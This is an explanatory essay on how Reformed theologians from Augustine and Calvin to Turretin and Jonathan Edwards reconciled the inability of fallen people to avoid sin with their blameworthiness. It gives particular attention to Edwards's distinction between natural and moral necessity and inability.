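# Moral and natural necessity in Reformed accounts of sin

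## The problem of sin that cannot be avoided

Reformed theology, the Protestant tradition that descends from John Calvin (1509–1564), holds that human beings in their present condition cannot stop sinning unless God changes them. It also holds that God justly blames them for the sins they commit in that condition. Critics have long thought that anyone who accepts the first claim has to give up the second. The American minister Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758) made the best-known attempt to keep both. He argued that people can be blamed for what their own motives make necessary (moral necessity), but not for what would happen whatever they wanted (natural necessity).

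### Sin, the fall and grace

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) treats sin as something people do or fail to do, as a disposition, and as a state. The doctrine of original sin concerns the state. In Genesis, God makes the first man and woman good, and they disobey him, which theologians call the fall. Original sin is the damaged condition that their descendants share because of it. Copan's *Original Sin and Christian Philosophy* (2003) quotes the rhyme that taught Puritan children the doctrine in the *New England Primer*, "In Adam's fall / We sinned all." Christians disagree about how much of the story is history. Some philosophers, including Kant, have accepted that there are sinful acts and habits but rejected the inherited state.

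Grace is God's favour towards people who have not earned it. It includes forgiveness, but the dispute over blame concerns grace as a power by which God enables and moves a person to will what they did not will before. Most Christian churches teach that fallen people need this help. They differ over how much a person can do before receiving it and whether a person can refuse it.

The Westminster Confession is a convenient text for the Reformed answer to those questions. An assembly of ministers that the English Parliament had summoned in 1643 drew it up in 1646, and Presbyterian churches still use it. Its ninth chapter, *Of free will*, became law in Scotland in 1690 and has five short articles. According to the first, which concerns human beings in general, God gave the will a natural liberty, so that nothing forces it and no "absolute necessity of nature" fixes it on good or evil (quoted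 in modern spelling from the Bible Presbyterian Church's *Westminster Confession of Faith Chapter 9*).

The other four articles describe the will in four conditions. Before the fall, people had the power to will and do what pleased God, but could lose it. Since the fall, man "hath wholly lost all ability of will to any spiritual good accompanying salvation", and so can neither convert himself nor prepare himself for conversion. God's grace frees the convert to will spiritual good again, but only partly, because some corruption remains and the convert also wills evil. The will becomes "perfectly and immutably free to do good alone" only in heaven.

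In the third article, the ministers denied only that fallen people can will the good that goes with salvation. They did not deny that an unconverted person can keep a promise, nurse a sick neighbour or choose between two honest trades. They explained the inability by describing the fallen person as "altogether averse from that good, and dead in sin". Aversion concerns what a person wants, while death suggests a plain lack of power. The sinner is fairly easy to blame if the inability is understood as aversion, but very hard to blame if it is understood as death.

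The fifth article is also relevant to the dispute. The ministers called the saints in heaven free even though the saints cannot sin, so the ministers cannot have thought that freedom always requires the ability to choose otherwise.

A person who is unable to turn to God is also unable to avoid sin, because God commands people to love him. Augustine's *On Man's Perfection in Righteousness* (about 415) counts as sin any case in which the love a person owes is missing or less than it should be, "whether it can be avoided by the human will or not". Someone who cannot love God is therefore constantly breaking the chief commandment, however decently they behave otherwise.

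### The argument and its history

The objection to all this fits in three lines:

1. No one is to blame for what they cannot avoid.
2. Fallen people, without grace, cannot avoid sinning.
3. So fallen people, without grace, are not to blame for sinning.

If "cannot avoid" has the same meaning throughout, the conclusion follows. Anyone who still wants to blame the sinner must deny a premise or show that the phrase changes meaning between premises.

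The objection is much older than Calvin. Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, wrote his treatise because two fellow bishops had sent him a paper of short arguments that was circulating in Sicily under the name of Caelestius, an ally of the monk Pelagius, who taught that people can live without sin. Caelestius began by arguing that if sin cannot be avoided, it is not sin, and if it can be avoided, a person can live without it. He inferred that unavoidable sin does not exist, which goes further than the conclusion in the three lines above. A milder critic would say only that the sinner has an excuse.

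Augustine compared the sinner to a lame man who could be treated. People rightly tell the man that he ought not to limp, although he cannot walk straight until the medicine has worked, and the command is useful because it sends him to the doctor. The comparison explains why someone might be commanded to do what he cannot yet do, but it does little to justify blaming him, since nobody blames a lame man for limping. To justify blame, Augustine needed a further claim. When Caelestius asked whose fault the inability was, he answered that human beings fell into this necessity by their own will and cannot get out of it by their own will. In the same way, a driver too drunk to brake is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink. The principle is harder to accept when applied to Adam's descendants, because none of them was there to make the choice. The Reformed inherited this difficulty along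 with Augustine's answer.

Edwards answered the eighteenth-century form of the argument in *A Careful and Strict Enquiry into the Modern Prevailing Notions* (1754), usually called *Freedom of the Will*. His congregation at Northampton, Massachusetts, had dismissed him in 1750, and he was running a mission to Native Americans at Stockbridge when the book came out. Its main targets are three English writers. Daniel Whitby (1638–1726) was a Church of England clergyman who had attacked the Calvinist doctrines point by point. Thomas Chubb (1679–1747) was so far from orthodoxy that Edwards thought it unfair to class other Arminians with him. The third, whom Edwards never names, was the hymn-writer Isaac Watts (1674–1748), who had published his essay on the will anonymously.

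Edwards called the position he opposed "Arminian." The word comes from the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius (1560–1609), who broke with strict Calvinism over predestination, but Edwards used it more broadly. Pendergraft, in *Freedom of the Will (Doctrine)* (2017), describes it as an umbrella term for anyone who gave human agency an essential part in accepting God's grace. Edwards admitted in his preface that he had thought of avoiding the label but found he could not write the book without it. He wanted a short name for the belief that responsibility needs a self-determining will that nothing necessitates, and he said that some who held this belief, including the anonymous essayist, were not Arminians in other respects.

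### Which premise each side rejects

Whitby was sure that no one is to blame for what they cannot avoid. "Who can blame a person for doing what he could not help?" he asked, in a passage that Edwards quotes. He therefore had to hold that fallen people can avoid sinning. He argued that God never abandons anyone to sin so completely that their will must choose evil, and that a strong bent towards evil can make doing good extremely difficult but not impossible.

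Whitby had insisted that necessity and guilt exclude each other, but he also wrote that Adam had the power to stay innocent and that "our nature never had so". Edwards replied that if people lack the power to be innocent, they are necessarily guilty of something. Other Arminians tried to avoid this problem by saying that God has withdrawn the old law, which required perfect obedience, and now asks only for sincere effort, which fallen people can manage. Edwards objected that people's remaining imperfections would then break no law, since the new law allows them and the old one no longer applies. They would therefore not be sins, yet these same writers taught that Christ died to make up for them. This objection seriously weakens the idea of a relaxed law, but it does not affect an Arminian who drops that idea and says instead that grace can make full obedience possible.

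Other Arminians conceded the inability and said that grace removes it. The clergyman Henry Stebbing granted that original sin leaves people "utterly disabled" for meeting God's condition of pardon, but held that God gives everyone enough grace to meet it. On this view the second premise is true of people without grace, but everyone has grace. Edwards objected that this help would then not be grace. If it would be cruel and unjust of God to demand the condition without supplying the power to meet it, then God owes people that power, and giving people what they are owed is not a kindness. Stebbing could have answered that the kindness lies in offering pardon at all. A man who freely invites a penniless friend to visit him abroad may then owe her the fare, but inviting her was still a kindness.

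The Reformed writer replies that each premise is true only in its own sense of "cannot", so the two do not connect. A prisoner in chains cannot leave his cell. A man who hates his brother cannot bring himself to write to him, though he has pen, paper and time. Nobody blames the prisoner for staying, but most people blame the man for his silence. On this view, people are not to blame for what they cannot avoid in the prisoner's sense, but fallen people can avoid sinning in that sense. They cannot avoid it in the sense that applies to the man who hates his brother, and that kind of inability does not remove blame. Reformed theologians before Edwards had drawn a similar line between necessity and compulsion. The defence depends on whether the man's hatred differs from the chains in a way that matters to blame. An objector will say that the hatred is also a constraint, only an internal one, and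 that the man did not create it.

### Duty, excuse and determinism

Caelestius also put the argument in terms of duty, arguing that if a man is not able to be without sin, "then he ought not". Philosophers now call the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it "ought implies can". It resembles the premise that no one is to blame for what they cannot avoid, but it concerns duty rather than blame, and one could be true without the other.

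A justification differs from an excuse. Someone who smashes a neighbour's window to pull a child out of a fire has a justification, because breaking the window was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Someone who smashes it honestly believing it is her own has done something wrong but is not to blame, so she has an excuse. An inability could work like an excuse, so that the duty stands and the person who fails in it is blameless. But if "ought" implies "can", the inability cancels the duty, and there is no wrong to excuse.

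Whitby asked who could blame a person for what he could not help, and he quoted an early Christian writer who asked why God commands at all "if man hath no free-will and power to obey". A Reformed theologian therefore has to show both that God may command what fallen people cannot do and that God may blame them for not doing it. Proving the first would not prove the second, as Augustine's lame man shows. Edwards discussed blame and then command in separate sections of his third part.

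Determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens, so that only one future is possible. Theological determinism holds that God causes every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Philosophers often state it as the thesis that a person can be free and responsible for a choice even if earlier causes fully determined it. Incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians, in this non-political sense, are incompatibilists who hold that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

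The inability described in the Westminster Confession differs from determinism. A person could accept the third article and still think that nothing settles in advance which of several sins a fallen person will commit, or which everyday choices he will make. Edwards went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jonathan Edwards* (2002), he thought that undetermined choices would make salvation depend partly on human beings and so limit God's sovereignty. In his system, then, necessity governs every choice that anyone makes, fallen or not, including good choices. If necessity as such removed blame, it would also remove praise.

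This makes the defence more ambitious but also raises a further problem. If God can determine a choice without removing its freedom, he could have caused everyone always to choose well, freely, and a compatibilist who believes in God has to explain why he did not. Edwards thought the opposing view had worse consequences. In *Original Sin* (1758), he wrote that if "modern divines" could establish that moral agency needs a self-determining will, they would hold an "impregnable castle" in every controversy with the Reformed, including those over original sin, grace and election.

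## Necessity and compulsion from Calvin to Turretin

Long before Edwards, Protestants answered the charge that no one is to blame for unavoidable sin by distinguishing necessity from compulsion. Martin Luther (1483–1546), the German friar who began the Reformation, did so in *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), his reply to the Dutch scholar Erasmus. Luther held that people without God's Spirit do evil necessarily, meaning that they cannot change their own will, but he denied that anything forces them. Officers have to drag a thief to the gallows, whereas sinners, in Luther's view, do what they like doing.

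He found evidence for this in how people react when someone stops them. Force can keep a man from acting on a strong desire, but he resents it, which he would not do if his will had changed. A gambler whose wife has hidden his wages stays at home but still wants to gamble as much as ever. The example distinguishes force from willing, but it gives no reason to blame the gambler for a desire he cannot get rid of.

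Luther also made the much larger claim that "all things happen by absolute necessity", as quoted in Lane's *Did Calvin Believe in Freewill?* (1981). Luther rejected the distinction medieval theologians had drawn between what must be so in itself and what must be so only given something else, but Calvin accepted it. Calvin wrote that Christ's bones were as breakable as anyone's, yet it was impossible for them to break, because God had determined otherwise. Lane admits that scholars disagree about how far the two men differed. Still, the distinction allowed Calvin to treat the sinner's bondage and God's control of events as separate matters, although he believed in both.

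### Calvin and the willing slave

In the second chapter of book two of the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, a handbook of doctrine that he enlarged until 1559, Calvin asked whether Christians should keep the phrase "free will." As Lane explains, Calvin would accept the phrase if it meant only that people do wrong by their own will and not under compulsion. But he thought it a grand title for so small a thing, and he feared that most people would take it to mean that they were masters of their own minds and could turn to good or evil as they pleased. He advised dropping the phrase but did not object if others used it without making this mistake. Choy, in a dissertation on the Reformers, treats this rejection of the term as unusual in Calvin's generation.

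Calvin made his main argument in the third chapter, titled *Every Thing Proceeding from the Corrupt Nature of Man Damnable* in one English translation. He argued that the fall took away the soundness of the will but not the will itself. A fallen person sins "not forced or unwilling, but voluntarily, by a most forward bias of the mind", yet can move only towards evil. He said people found this harsh because they could not tell necessity from compulsion, and he reminded them that God is necessarily good and the devil necessarily wicked, though both act willingly.

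For support, Calvin turned to the French abbot Bernard of Clairvaux (1090–1153). In a sermon on the Song of Songs, Bernard wrote that sin does a sort of violence to the will, but that this violence comes from the will itself and not from nature. The necessity is real because the will cannot throw it off, but it is no excuse, because the will produced it. The soul is therefore "guilty because free, and enslaved because guilty". The quotation also let Calvin claim that his doctrine was old, and that Augustine had taught it and the monasteries had kept it to themselves.

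Bernard gave two reasons for blaming sinners. Their bondage consists in how they now will, and the will "when it was free, made itself the slave of sin". Only Adam did the latter, so the second reason brings back the difficulty in Augustine's answer to Caelestius. Lane thinks Calvin made the difficulty worse. Augustine had said that everyone somehow sinned in Adam, whereas Calvin held people guilty of their own corruption but traced that corruption to another man.

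Calvin also rejected both halves of Caelestius's old argument. In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* he objected that the second half, that people can avoid sin if it is voluntary, "leaps from voluntary to free", when a person can act voluntarily without having a free choice. As Lane notes, Calvin simply denied that responsibility requires the power to avoid sin. This reply is blunter than the one that distinguishes two senses of "cannot", and it will not satisfy someone who finds it obvious that no one is to blame for what they cannot avoid.

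### Pighius's objection

The Dutch Catholic theologian Albert Pighius rejected the distinction between necessity and compulsion. In 1542 he published ten books against the Reformers on free will and grace, and he argued that necessity implies compulsion, according to The Gospel Coalition's *Did John Calvin Believe in Free Will?* Calvin published his reply to the books on free will in 1543, a few weeks after Pighius died.

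In his reply to Pighius, Calvin defined four terms. A free will, as Pighius understood it, has the power to choose good or evil. A compelled will is one that an external force moves against its inclination. Calvin said that no such will could exist, because a will that does not move itself is not willing anything. A spontaneous will moves of its own accord. A bound will does too, but its corruption lets it choose only evil. The fallen will is therefore spontaneous and bound, but neither free nor compelled. Lane quotes Calvin as saying that if "free" means only "not compelled", he would count anyone who denied free will a heretic.

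Calvin drew on Aristotle's *Ethics* for his account of compulsion, as Paul Helm discusses in *voluntarism and ignorance* (2010). On Aristotle's definition, an act is forced if it begins outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it. Calvin's friend Peter Martyr Vermigli (1499–1562), an Italian Reformer who lectured on the *Ethics*, applied the same test to original sin. He conceded that people do not choose to inherit it, but argued that the acts that come from it are not compulsory, because they "have an internal principle". Vermigli also admitted that human laws may demand only what people can do, but he held that God's laws do require the impossible, so he limited "ought implies can" to civil life.

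Aristotle's definition answers Pighius by distinguishing compulsion from necessity. It is not a sufficient test for blame, however, because a sneeze begins inside the person who sneezes, yet nobody chooses to sneeze. Anyone who relies on the difference between internal and external origins therefore needs another way to distinguish sins from involuntary acts.

### Turretin's six kinds of necessity

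Francis Turretin (1623–1687) taught theology at the Geneva academy that Calvin had founded. His *Institutes of Elenctic Theology* (1679–1685) is "elenctic" because it proceeds by refuting opponents. On free choice, these were the Jesuits, the Socinians (who denied the Trinity) and the Remonstrants (the Dutch followers of Arminius). Woo (2016), in *The Difference Between Scotus And Turretin In Their Formulation Of The Doctrine*, agrees with earlier scholars that Turretin's contribution was to expand the discussion of necessity. Kim (2017), in *Francis Turretin On Human Free Choice*, sets Turretin's work against an old complaint that Reformed theologians denied free will and so undermined responsibility.

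Turretin began his tenth topic by saying that a free choice needs a judgement of reason before the act, and that the person must act willingly, without compulsion. Necessity removes freedom only if it takes away one of these. He then listed six kinds of necessity, which Kim gives with their section numbers, and concluded that two remove freedom and four do not.

Compulsion by an outside agent removes freedom because it takes away willingness. If two bouncers carry a drunk out of a bar, he leaves, but not willingly.

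Physical or brute necessity comes from a blind impulse of nature. Fire burns dry wood, and a dog bolts after a rabbit, without deliberation. This necessity also removes freedom, because no judgement of reason comes before the act. A sneeze is necessary in this way because the person does not decide to sneeze, even though the cause may be internal.

On Turretin's view, every creature necessarily depends on God, since nothing exists or acts without God. This necessity leaves freedom intact because God moves each creature according to its own nature, and human beings by nature deliberate and want things. Suppose a woman decides to telephone her sister. Turretin would say that God directs the decision through her own thinking and affection, so that she still judges and acts willingly. He did not explain how God can settle a choice without forcing it. Calvin had said that God does this "in a wonderful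 and inconceivable manner", and Turretin's account leaves much of the mystery unexplained.

Rational necessity means that the will must follow the intellect's final practical judgement about what to do here and now. Turretin considered this necessity part of freedom, because a will that ignored reason would be mere impulse. He said people choose evil only because something about it looks useful or pleasant.

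Turretin held that the will can go against a judgement that something is wrong, but never against the last comparative judgement. Adam judged that he must not eat the fruit, then judged it good for food, and ate. A man on a diet who takes a second slice of cake, knowing he should not, is an apparent counterexample, but on this account he has concluded that tonight the cake is worth it. The weakness of the explanation is that it fits every case, since the only sure sign of which judgement came last is what the person did.

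Moral necessity, which Turretin also called the necessity of slavery, arises from good or bad habits. An honest shopkeeper cannot bring herself to short-change a child, nor can a practised flatterer bring himself to tell his employer the truth. According to Turretin, a will steeped in such habits cannot help acting on them and cannot give them up. But it still acts willingly and on a judgement, so the sinner who "cannot but sin" nevertheless sins "most freely and with the highest freedom".

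Turretin cited Aristotle here. Woo explains that Aristotle wanted to show that bad people do not receive their characters passively, because good and bad actions are in their power. That reasoning fits the flatterer, who acquired the habit by flattering, but not a newborn child of Adam, whose corruption, on Turretin's view, comes before any act.

The last kind is the necessity of the event. Whatever exists must exist while it exists, and whatever God foresees will certainly happen. If a neighbour sees Anna weeding her garden, then Anna must be weeding, but his seeing her does not make her weed. In the same way, Turretin argued, certainty does not change the kind of cause that produces an event, and the cause may be a free choice. The comparison covers only knowledge, but Turretin's God also decrees what happens, and decreeing an event is more than knowing about it. Any answer to this objection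 has to come from Turretin's account of dependence on God.

### Willingness and indifference

The Jesuit Luis de Molina (1535–1600) would have said that the list leaves out what makes a choice free. He held that an agent is free if, with everything needed for acting in place, the agent can still act or not act. Turretin called this power indifference. It amounts to unconditional ability, the ability to choose otherwise when everything before the choice stays the same.

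Turretin granted that the will is indifferent when considered by itself, apart from what moves it to act. A juror who has not made up her mind, for example, can vote either way. But he denied that she can still vote either way once she has concluded that the defendant is guilty, and God's decree and the other conditions of acting are in place. Kim compares this to Aristotle's example of a sitting man, who has the power to stand but cannot sit and stand at once.

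Like Calvin, Turretin pointed to God and the devil, but he also argued from the desire for happiness. No one, he wrote, "can bring himself to be miserable". People therefore seek happiness necessarily, yet they seek nothing more willingly. If the most willing act involves no indifference, freedom cannot consist in indifference. Turretin held that it consists in rational willingness, by which a person does what he pleases on a previous judgement of reason. Helm (2018), in *Francis Turretin and Jonathan Edwards on Compatibilism*, maintains that this makes him a compatibilist, but this is disputed.

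Molina could accept that everyone necessarily wants to be happy and still insist that people must be able to choose otherwise in how they pursue happiness. People blame one another for the means they choose, such as cheating a partner or neglecting a child, not for wanting to be happy. Turretin's argument from happiness does not answer this reply, so he has to rely on his claim that the will always follows the last practical judgement.

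### Four kinds of liberty

Medieval theologians, Bernard among them, had divided freedom into freedom from necessity, from sin and from misery. Calvin complained that Peter Lombard, whose textbook had spread this scheme, confused necessity with compulsion. Turretin corrected the scheme by specifying which kind of necessity each liberty excludes. Clark's *Turretin On The Covenant Of Nature (3)* reprints the division from Turretin's eighth topic, and Heidelblog's *Turretin On The Covenant Of Nature (4)* adds the passage about who has each liberty.

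| Liberty | Necessity it excludes | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A creature's dependence on its maker | God alone |
| Liberty from compulsion | Force | Every human being, fallen or not |
| Rational liberty | The blind impulse of animals and lifeless things | Every human being, fallen or not |
| Liberty from slavery | Slavery to sin and misery | Adam before the fall, but not fallen people in the state of sin |

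Turretin called liberty from compulsion and rational liberty "essential", because human beings have them in every condition. Liberty from slavery is "accidental", meaning that a person can lose it and still be a free agent. So he could agree with Calvin that sinners have lost a real freedom, while holding that they keep the freedom on which blame depends. No liberty in the table excludes rational necessity. Turretin thought such a liberty would be disastrous, since a will that ignored practical judgement would be "an irrational appetite", capable of seeking evil as evil.

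For Turretin, moral necessity takes away the sinner's liberty from slavery. Edwards used the phrase "moral necessity" much more widely, for the sure connection between any inclination or motive and the choice that follows from it. If a man with no settled taste in food orders soup because the day is cold, he acts from rational necessity in Turretin's terms, since no habit binds him, but Edwards would have called this moral necessity. Before Edwards, the theologians at Saumur in France had already used "moral" in another sense, for an inability that lies in the will.

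## How Edwards defines natural and moral necessity

Edwards defined his terms in a way that lets "moral necessity" apply to every choice, from murder to what to eat. Part I of *Freedom of the Will*, as printed in *The Works of President Edwards* (1851), consists of five short sections of definitions, covering the will, its motives, necessity, the division of necessity into natural and moral, and liberty.

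### The will and its motives

Edwards defined the will as "that by which the mind chooses any thing", and an act of will as a choice. Refusing is also choosing, since someone who refuses a drink chooses to go without it. Edwards treated liking, disliking and being pleased the same way, and later in the book he counted affections such as love and gratitude as acts of the will. On this usage, a man's hatred of his brother belongs to his will, so he cannot blame it on a separate faculty of feeling.

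The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) had distinguished willing from preferring and desiring. *Freedom of the Will (Doctrine)* notes that Edwards took up many of Locke's methods, but Edwards rejected this distinction. Locke had observed that a man might prefer flying to walking, yet nobody would say that he wills to fly. Edwards replied that what a person wills directly is a movement of the body. A man who wills to walk prefers, from moment to moment, to move his legs. He does not prefer any movement as a way of flying, because he expects none to work.

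Locke also imagined someone who tries to persuade another person as a favour to a friend, while hoping to fail. His will and desire seem opposed, but Edwards pointed out that they concern different things. The speaker wills to say the words and, all things considered, wants to. He wants them to have no effect, and he does not will that they have any. Edwards needed this reply because, if people could will what they did not on the whole want, their inclinations would not determine their choices.

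In the next section, *Concerning the Determination of the Will*, Edwards argues that the "strongest motive" determines what a person chooses. By a motive he means everything that moves a person towards a choice, whether one consideration or many acting together. The person must perceive or think of it, since what never enters the mind cannot attract it. A motive's strength is its "previous tendency" to move the will, meaning the tendency it has before the person chooses.

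Edwards also says that the will "always is as the greatest apparent good is". By "good" he means only what is agreeable to the person at that moment. A drunkard with liquor in front of him may judge that tomorrow's misery will outweigh tonight's pleasure, and still drink. He is choosing between drinking now and not drinking now, and drinking now suits him better. How agreeable an option seems depends partly on the pleasure expected from it, how near and certain that pleasure is, and how vividly the person imagines it. The drunkard, for example, imagines the taste of the liquor more vividly than the next day's headache. The person's temper also matters, whether it comes from nature, education, example or custom.

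Edwards holds that reason is only one influence on the will, and that other influences often outweigh it. He therefore accepts the claim that the will follows the last dictate of the understanding, but only if "understanding" includes everything the mind perceives. If "the last dictate of the understanding" means what reason judges best for a person's lifelong happiness, he thinks the claim is plainly false.

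Edwards's theory that people choose what appears most agreeable may be true only by definition. He admits that a thing's appearing most agreeable and the mind's preferring it "seem hardly to be properly and perfectly distinct". If they are the same, the theory means only that people choose what they choose. His substantial claim is that motives have a strength before the choice and that this strength determines it. But he offers no way to measure that strength except by seeing what the person does, and Turretin's account of the last practical judgement has the same weakness. Edwards relies on everyday experience, in which people who do as they please do what suits them best. He adds that even if he has misdescribed what makes a motive strong, his main claim still stands.

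Lecture slides from the University of Michigan call this a "mechanical picture of the will". The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) objected to such a picture. As the Princeton theologian Archibald Alexander reports in *The Division of Motives, Into Rational and Animal*, Reid held that animal motives push blindly, while rational motives work by giving reasons. The two kinds have no common scale, so the mind itself must decide between them. In Edwards's favour, a hungry man on a diet does feel appetite and resolution competing, but that feeling does not show that one was already stronger before he reached for the cake.

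### Necessity as a sure connection

Edwards says that in ordinary speech, a thing is necessary to us when it will happen whatever we do to prevent it, and impossible when all our efforts to bring it about would be useless. We learn "must" and "cannot" in this sense as children, and we associate them so strongly with failed effort that when we use them in a technical sense, we slip back into the ordinary one without noticing. Edwards thought that much of the dispute about free will came from this slip.

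Philosophers use "necessary" more widely, to include cases without any opposition, as when they say that God existed necessarily before there was anyone to resist him. Edwards found the usual definition, that a necessary thing cannot be otherwise, unsatisfactory because "cannot" needs explaining as much as "necessary" does. He defined philosophical necessity as "the full and fixed connection between the things signified by the subject and predicate" of a proposition. This amounts to certainty in things themselves, so an eclipse can be certain in this sense even if nobody has predicted it.

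Edwards thought that such a connection could arise in three ways. Some things are connected in themselves, as two and two are with four. Others are certain because they have already happened, as it is now certain that the Northampton congregation dismissed Edwards in 1750. Others follow from something that is certain in one of these ways, which Edwards calls a "Necessity of consequence". A future event can be necessary only in this last way, because it has not happened yet, and if it were necessary in itself it would always have existed. So if tomorrow's choice is already necessary, it must be because of its connection with something that exists today or existed before.

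Edwards also distinguishes what is necessary in general from what is necessary for a particular person. If a roof collapses on a sleeping man, the collapse is necessary for him, whether or not the whole state of the world made it certain, because nothing he willed at the time contributed to it.

The word "contingent" similarly has two senses. In everyday speech, a contingent event is one whose causes nobody can trace, such as a chance meeting at a station. In disputes about the will, it is an event with no earlier ground that makes it certain. Edwards accepted that some events are contingent in the first sense but denied that any choice is contingent in the second.

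### Two kinds of necessity

In *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability*, Edwards defines moral necessity as the necessity that arises from "moral causes, as the strength of inclination, or motives", and connects them with the choices and actions that follow. He sets aside two senses in which earlier writers had used the term, the pressure of duty and the high probability on which sensible people act. A cruel inclination is as much a moral cause as a kind one, so "moral" here does not mean virtuous.

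For Edwards, natural necessity comes from natural causes. A wounded person feels pain, a person with open eyes sees what is in front of him in good light, and an unsupported body falls. Edwards says that a person also agrees by natural necessity that two and two make four once he understands the words. A belief can be naturally necessary if it arises without any choice, so the distinction between natural and moral necessity is not the same as the one between body and mind.

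Edwards's first claim about the distinction is that moral necessity "may be as absolute, as natural Necessity". He expects everyone to grant that acting against a strong motive is difficult. A person with twenty degrees of strength can overcome ten degrees of difficulty, but not thirty or a thousand, because human power has limits. So when an inclination is strong enough, acting against it becomes impossible.

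If this argument works, it shows only that some motives could be irresistible. Edwards claims no more than that at this stage, but he eventually wants more, and the argument does not show that an ordinary choice between two nearly equal motives is necessary. It also fits his opponents' theory, in which the will itself resists motives, better than it fits his own, in which a person's strength to resist one motive has to come from other motives.

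His second claim is that the two necessities differ more in "the two terms connected" than in the nature of the connection. In moral necessity, the cause is a disposition or a motive, and the effect is an inclination, a choice or a voluntary action. A man who slips off a ladder falls by natural necessity, since neither the cause nor the effect is of that kind. Edwards grants that choice often arises from nature, as other events do. He suggests that people came to contrast nature with choice because they first noticed nature in the regular course of material things, which choice interrupts. For example, someone can choose to catch a cup that is falling from a table by a law of nature.

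Together these claims mean that hatred may bind a man as tightly as chains do. Edwards therefore cannot excuse the prisoner and blame the man who hates his brother by appealing to how tightly each is bound. The difference must lie in what binds them.

Edwards says that "necessity" is the wrong word for the moral kind. Something is ordinarily called necessary when opposition cannot prevent it, but a person cannot oppose his present choice with another choice at the same moment, any more than a body can move in two opposite directions at once. He developed the point in a letter to a Scottish minister, *Remarks on the Essays on the Principles of Morality and Natural Religion*, after learning that some people were using his book to defend Lord Kames. Kames, a Scottish judge, had argued that all human actions are necessary, that people therefore have no liberty, and that God gave them a false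 feeling of liberty for their own good.

In the letter, Edwards insisted that people do have liberty. He wrote that the necessity attached to acts of will "is more properly called certainty". He thought that words such as "unavoidable" do not apply to those acts in their proper sense, whereas Kames had applied them equally to choices and to physical events. In one respect Edwards was only changing the label, since the choice still follows without fail. But he was right that moral necessity never defeats a person's effort against his present choice, because nobody makes such an effort.

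### Being unable and being unwilling

After defining necessity, Edwards turns to inability. We are naturally unable to do something when we "cannot do it if we will", because of a defect in the understanding, a defect in the body, or an obstacle in external objects. For example, a small child cannot follow a tax form, a paralysed man cannot stand up, and a traveller cannot cross a flooded river. Moral inability consists in "the opposition or want of inclination". Edwards at first lists weak motives and strong contrary motives as separate causes, but then counts them as a lack of inclination, because someone without enough motive to do a thing is, in those circumstances, not inclined to do it.

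Edwards gives examples of moral inability in good people as well as bad ones. A loving child "may be unable to be willing to kill his father". The child could strike the blow but could not bring himself to want to. Another edition obscures this by shortening the phrase to "may be thus unable to kill his father". A drunkard may be unable to leave strong drink alone, a malicious man may be unable to do his enemy a kindness, and a very holy person may be unable to love wickedness. Moral inability is therefore not a fault in itself, since it can come from love as well as malice.

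Edwards divides moral inability into habitual and occasional. Habitual inability comes from a fixed inclination, or a lasting lack of one, and covers a whole class of acts. A man with no gratitude, for example, cannot perform grateful acts. Occasional inability concerns a single act and comes from the motives present at the time. A generous woman who hurries past a collecting tin to catch her train is morally unable to stop and give at that moment. If the prevailing motive always determines the choice, everyone has an occasional moral inability to do anything other than what they are doing.

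Edwards explains that people usually call only the habitual kind an inability because nobody can fight his present choice, but he can fight choices he expects to make later. A gambler who dreads Saturday's bets may give his brother his bank card on Monday, then find a way to bet on Saturday anyway. His effort fails, as a prisoner's does when he pulls at his chains, and Edwards says that a man in this condition may be in "miserable slavery". He also claims that people never fight such a habit for its own sake, only because of something that goes with it, such as the gambler's debts. That seems doubtful, since a woman may hate her own spite because it is spite, even when it does her no harm.

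In Part III, in *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey*, Edwards answers the objection that if everyone is morally unable to act otherwise than they do, the drunkard seems no worse off than someone who has just chosen tea over coffee. His answer is that inability is all or nothing at the moment of choice but can still be greater in one person than in another. A man who can lift at most a hundred pounds is as truly unable to lift a hundred and one as to lift ten thousand, but he is much further from being able to lift ten thousand. Similarly, someone whose motives only just favour staying at home cannot, with those motives, choose to go out, but a phone call from a friend might have changed his mind. Someone with a deep dread of company is much further from going.

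Edwards thought that the word "inability", used strictly, refers only to natural inability. The drunkard can keep the cup from his mouth, because his arm will obey him if he chooses. Edwards thought the point was even clearer for acts of will, because it is a contradiction to say that a man cannot will something even if he wills it. The drunkard lacks only the will to abstain, or in Edwards's phrase, "nothing is wanting but a will". Edwards concluded that moral inability does not excuse a person. Critics have long attacked the condition "if he will".

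Those words also create a difficulty for his own classification. Gratitude is an act or state of the will, so we cannot classify an inability to be grateful by asking whether the person could be grateful if he willed it. In Part III Edwards asks instead whether the person's understanding was capable of receiving the motive. Someone who has never heard of a benefactor's generosity, and had no means of hearing of it, cannot be grateful for it. By the definition in Part I this looks like moral inability, since the person lacks a sufficient motive. Edwards corrects that definition in Part III by considering why the motive is insufficient. The inability is moral if the cause is a "vile and ungrateful temper", and natural if the motive could not have reached the person's mind.

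| Person | Cannot | Kind of inability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunkard with liquor in front of him | Leave it alone | Moral, habitual | His arm would obey him, but his desire to drink prevails |
| Child who loves his father | Be willing to kill him | Moral, habitual | He may have the strength, but his love rules out the wish |
| Man blind from birth | See | Natural, from the body | Wanting to see does not give him sight |
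| Man with good eyes in a passing mist | See the view | Natural, from an outside object | His eyes work, but the mist is in the way |
| Man who can lift 100 pounds and no more | Lift 101 pounds | Natural, from the body | He fails however hard he tries |
| Person with no means of learning of a benefactor | Be grateful to the benefactor | Natural, from the understanding | The kindness never came within reach of his mind |
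| Ungrateful person who knows what the benefactor did | Be grateful to the benefactor | Moral, habitual | He knows enough, but his temper keeps the kindness from moving him |

The last two people both feel no gratitude and differ only in the reason. A man who burns his benefactor's letter unopened is also ignorant of the gift, but he had the means of learning about it. He therefore does not have the excuse of natural inability under Edwards's wording.

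Edwards then traces all natural inability to a lack of natural capacity or strength. An outside obstacle stops people only because their strength or understanding has limits. A locked door, for example, would not hold someone strong enough to break it.

### Liberty and moral agency

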